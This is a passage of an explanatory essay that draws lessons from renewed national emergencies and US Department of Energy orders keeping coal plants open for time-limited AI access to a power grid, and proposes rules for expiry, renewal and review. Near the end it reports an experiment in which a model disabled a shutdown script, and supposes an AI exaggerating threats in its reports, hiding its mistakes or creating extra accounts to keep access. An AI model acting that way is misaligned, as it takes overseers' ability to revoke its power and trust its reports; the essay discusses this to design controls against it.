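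Nearly all of the emergencies in force support economic sanctions or tariffs, for which US law requires an emergency declaration. Keeping sanctions on a hostile government for decades may be good policy, so a long-lasting emergency is not necessarily an abuse. But in these cases "emergency" no longer means something sudden or brief.

The emergency declared after the attacks of September 2001 has been renewed 25 times, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote that a related sanctions order from the same month became permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". Officials later used the order to address issues its drafters had not considered, including Venezuela and fentanyl.

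Congress rarely challenges national emergencies, and it has largely ignored its legal duty to consider every six months whether to end each one. On 5 November 2026 the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, and that day's Congressional Record contained four renewals, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026). The president can renew an emergency without a vote, but Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end one because he can veto its decision. In February 2026 the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind tariffs on Canada, according to FreightWaves' *House votes to overturn Trump’s tariffs on imports from Canada* (2026). Overriding a veto with the same turnout would have taken 287 votes.

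Some emergencies do end. President Bush took less than two months to end one declared after Hurricane Katrina, and in 2023 President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the covid-19 emergency. But emergency powers can outlast the emergency. When France's state of emergency was about to expire in 2017, parliament moved several of its measures into permanent law, including warrantless restrictions on people's movements, according to *Permanent Emergency*, an article published by Temple University.

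In November 2026 two law professors, Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, proposed a remedy much like Ackerman's. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) wants Congress to start limiting the executive's powers. The plan includes short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

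### Emergencies, democratic decline and disasters

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase. If the usual chance of decline in a year were 4%, it would rise to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

The result doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A civil war or an economic collapse could lead to both the emergency and the decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency to make this easier, in which case the plan is the cause. Researchers can statistically adjust for wars and recessions, but they can't measure a leader's private intentions.

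In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt examined whether constitutional emergency powers, which about nine in ten constitutions contain, help governments cope with disasters. They compared deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for the disasters' severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, and the effect was larger where an emergency was easier to declare. The economists had not expected this, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

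Their finding has a similar weakness, because countries with poor public services may be more likely both to write strong emergency powers into their constitutions and to lose many lives in an earthquake. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that more power in a crisis means a better response. Neither study involved AI systems, and neither can provide a failure rate for request (b).

### The 90-day orders to power plants

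A more recent example comes from the power grid. Under the Federal Power Act, the US Department of Energy may order a power plant to run during an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity. If the order might conflict with environmental law, it lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it.

In May 2025, the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available, eight days before it was due to close. It issued a second order in August and a third in November, which ran until 17 February 2026. It also repeatedly renewed an order for the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, and in December 2025 it issued orders for coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado. The national energy emergency that President Trump declared separately in January 2025 was in its second year when the Brennan Center updated its list in June 2026.

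The department justified the Campbell orders by the risk of electricity shortages. Michigan officials disputed that there was an emergency and challenged the orders in court. The region kept its power, but that doesn't show whether the orders were needed, because nobody can observe the same months without the plant. If a utility gave an AI system control of the breakers and no blackout followed, the system's supporters could wrongly treat that as proof that it was necessary.

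The 90-day limit technically worked, because each order ended on time. But the department that decided there was an emergency and issued the first order also decided whether to renew it. A legal challenge can easily take longer than 90 days, and by then a new order may be in force.

### What carries over to AI access

Three weaknesses of emergency powers are likely to recur with AI access. The most serious is that the person who wants the power often judges whether there is an emergency. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Presidents declared an average of about seven national emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). The Brennan Center lists 11 in the following 13 months. Control-room operators who get extra AI help whenever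 they declare an emergency may start declaring more of them.

Renewal also becomes routine. An official who lets access lapse will get the blame if the grid fails the next day, while one who renews it is unlikely to be blamed for a slow loss of control. Software that makes credentials expire by default would end grants that everyone has forgotten, but it wouldn't stop officials from renewing the others every time. Emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act already expire by default, and presidents still routinely renew them.

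Exceptions also become precedents. The next manager can cite one successful night with the AI system when asking for 60 breakers, or for access during an ordinary storm. But some lasting change is good. Posner, in *Emergencies and political change*, argues that emergencies can free governments from an outdated status quo. If a crisis shows that an AI system runs part of the grid better than people do, the utility should be able to keep using it, but it should apply for ordinary permission, with ordinary tests, rather than rely on repeated emergency grants.

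### Skills, dependence and resistance

AI access is in one respect easier to end than a president's emergency powers, because a server can stop issuing credentials and the system will lose access even if no official is willing to end it. That solves only the technical problem, since operators still have to run the grid without the system.

People may lose that ability quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, and a heavier workload may explain part of the drop. Operators might also lose skills if emergency access is renewed for six months, though they won't from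 a single six-hour grant.

Lost skills also distort the break-even test. In the earlier grid-control example, the gain from access (g) was 0.3, and officials could accept a chance of grave harm (m) of up to 12%. Suppose g was 0.3 because crews would fail in 50% of emergencies alone and in 20% with the system. If, after a year of renewals, crews would fail in 70% alone and still in 20% with the system, g rises to 0.5 and the acceptable m rises to 20%.

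The AI system hasn't improved, but the test now permits a more dangerous one because the crews have got worse. For a planned renewal, officials should calculate g from how well crews performed before the system arrived, and pay for retraining if crews have fallen below that level. Officials can't do this during an actual attack, because the crews on duty are the only ones available, so the utility has to prevent the decline beforehand.

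Other parts of an organisation can also come to depend on the system. A utility may cut its night shift or let suppliers build products around the system, as contractors did with Claude before the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove it. Each decision may save money, but together they can make a temporary grant practically impossible to revoke, even though nobody chose to make it permanent.

A capable AI system might also influence whether its access is withdrawn. If it writes the situation report, it can exaggerate the threat or leave out its own mistakes, either deliberately or because of a bias in its training. It could also create another account before its credentials expire. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs.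 When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven. The setting was artificial and the model is now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current system would behave on a power grid. But a utility shouldn't rely on an AI system's cooperation to end its access.

In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people can't take back a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it would rather avoid for now. It also wants Claude to refuse power it shouldn't have, and to cooperate when people oversee or revoke the power it does have.

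This is an unusually direct statement from a supplier with a commercial interest in wider use of its models. But it describes Anthropic's aims, and only testing can show whether a model behaves that way. The constitution covers the company's general models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government using a specialised model would need to ask which parts apply.

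### Rules for expiry, renewal and review

The following rules would apply the lessons of emergency powers to request (b). The numbers are suggestions that a utility should adjust after drills.

1. **Expiry.** Access ends after six hours unless somebody renews it. It also ends after 24 hours in total, and nobody can extend that limit, just as nobody could extend a Roman dictator's six months.
2. **Renewal.** The shift manager may ask for a renewal but not approve it, and neither may anyone who approved the original grant. The first renewal requires one approver, the second two and the third three. They come from a standing panel of engineers whom the utility doesn't employ.
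3. **Evidence.** Each renewal starts with a blank form. Approvers speak to substation staff and read the logs themselves, and they don't rely on the AI system's summary or on the previous approval.
4. **Handover.** Before the second renewal, operators run at least one region without the AI system for 30 minutes, if they can do so safely. If they can't manage, approvers may still renew, but the utility must call in extra crews at once.
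5. **Removal.** When access ends, engineers disconnect the link, replace every credential the system could have seen, and look for accounts or scheduled commands it may have created.
6. **Review.** The independent engineers who report within 30 days also examine any requests that officials refused. The regulator publishes the number of grants and renewals each year, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
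7. **Repeated use.** After a third grant within 12 months, the utility must apply for ordinary permission or explain how it will manage without the system.

Approvers alone would not be enough, so the 24-hour limit is essential. With the invented figures used earlier, an unnecessary grant would pass all three renewals 53% of the time (0.9⁶, since six approvals are needed), and a necessary grant would pass them 89% of the time.

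The other requests need different time limits. Read-only advice under request (a) could run for a week between renewals, because operators can ignore it at any time. Under request (c), crews should switch off automatic interceptor assignment when the raid is over. Request (d) has no renewal rule because nobody may grant it.

If an attack lasts longer than 24 hours, operators can keep the system as an adviser and carry out its recommendations by hand, with the extra crews they called in earlier. This will be slower, and some districts may lose power as a result. A manager who is convinced that people will die unless the system keeps control could still break the limit as Gross describes, telling the regulator immediately and accepting the consequences. She would need other people's help, because the server would already have stopped issuing credentials.
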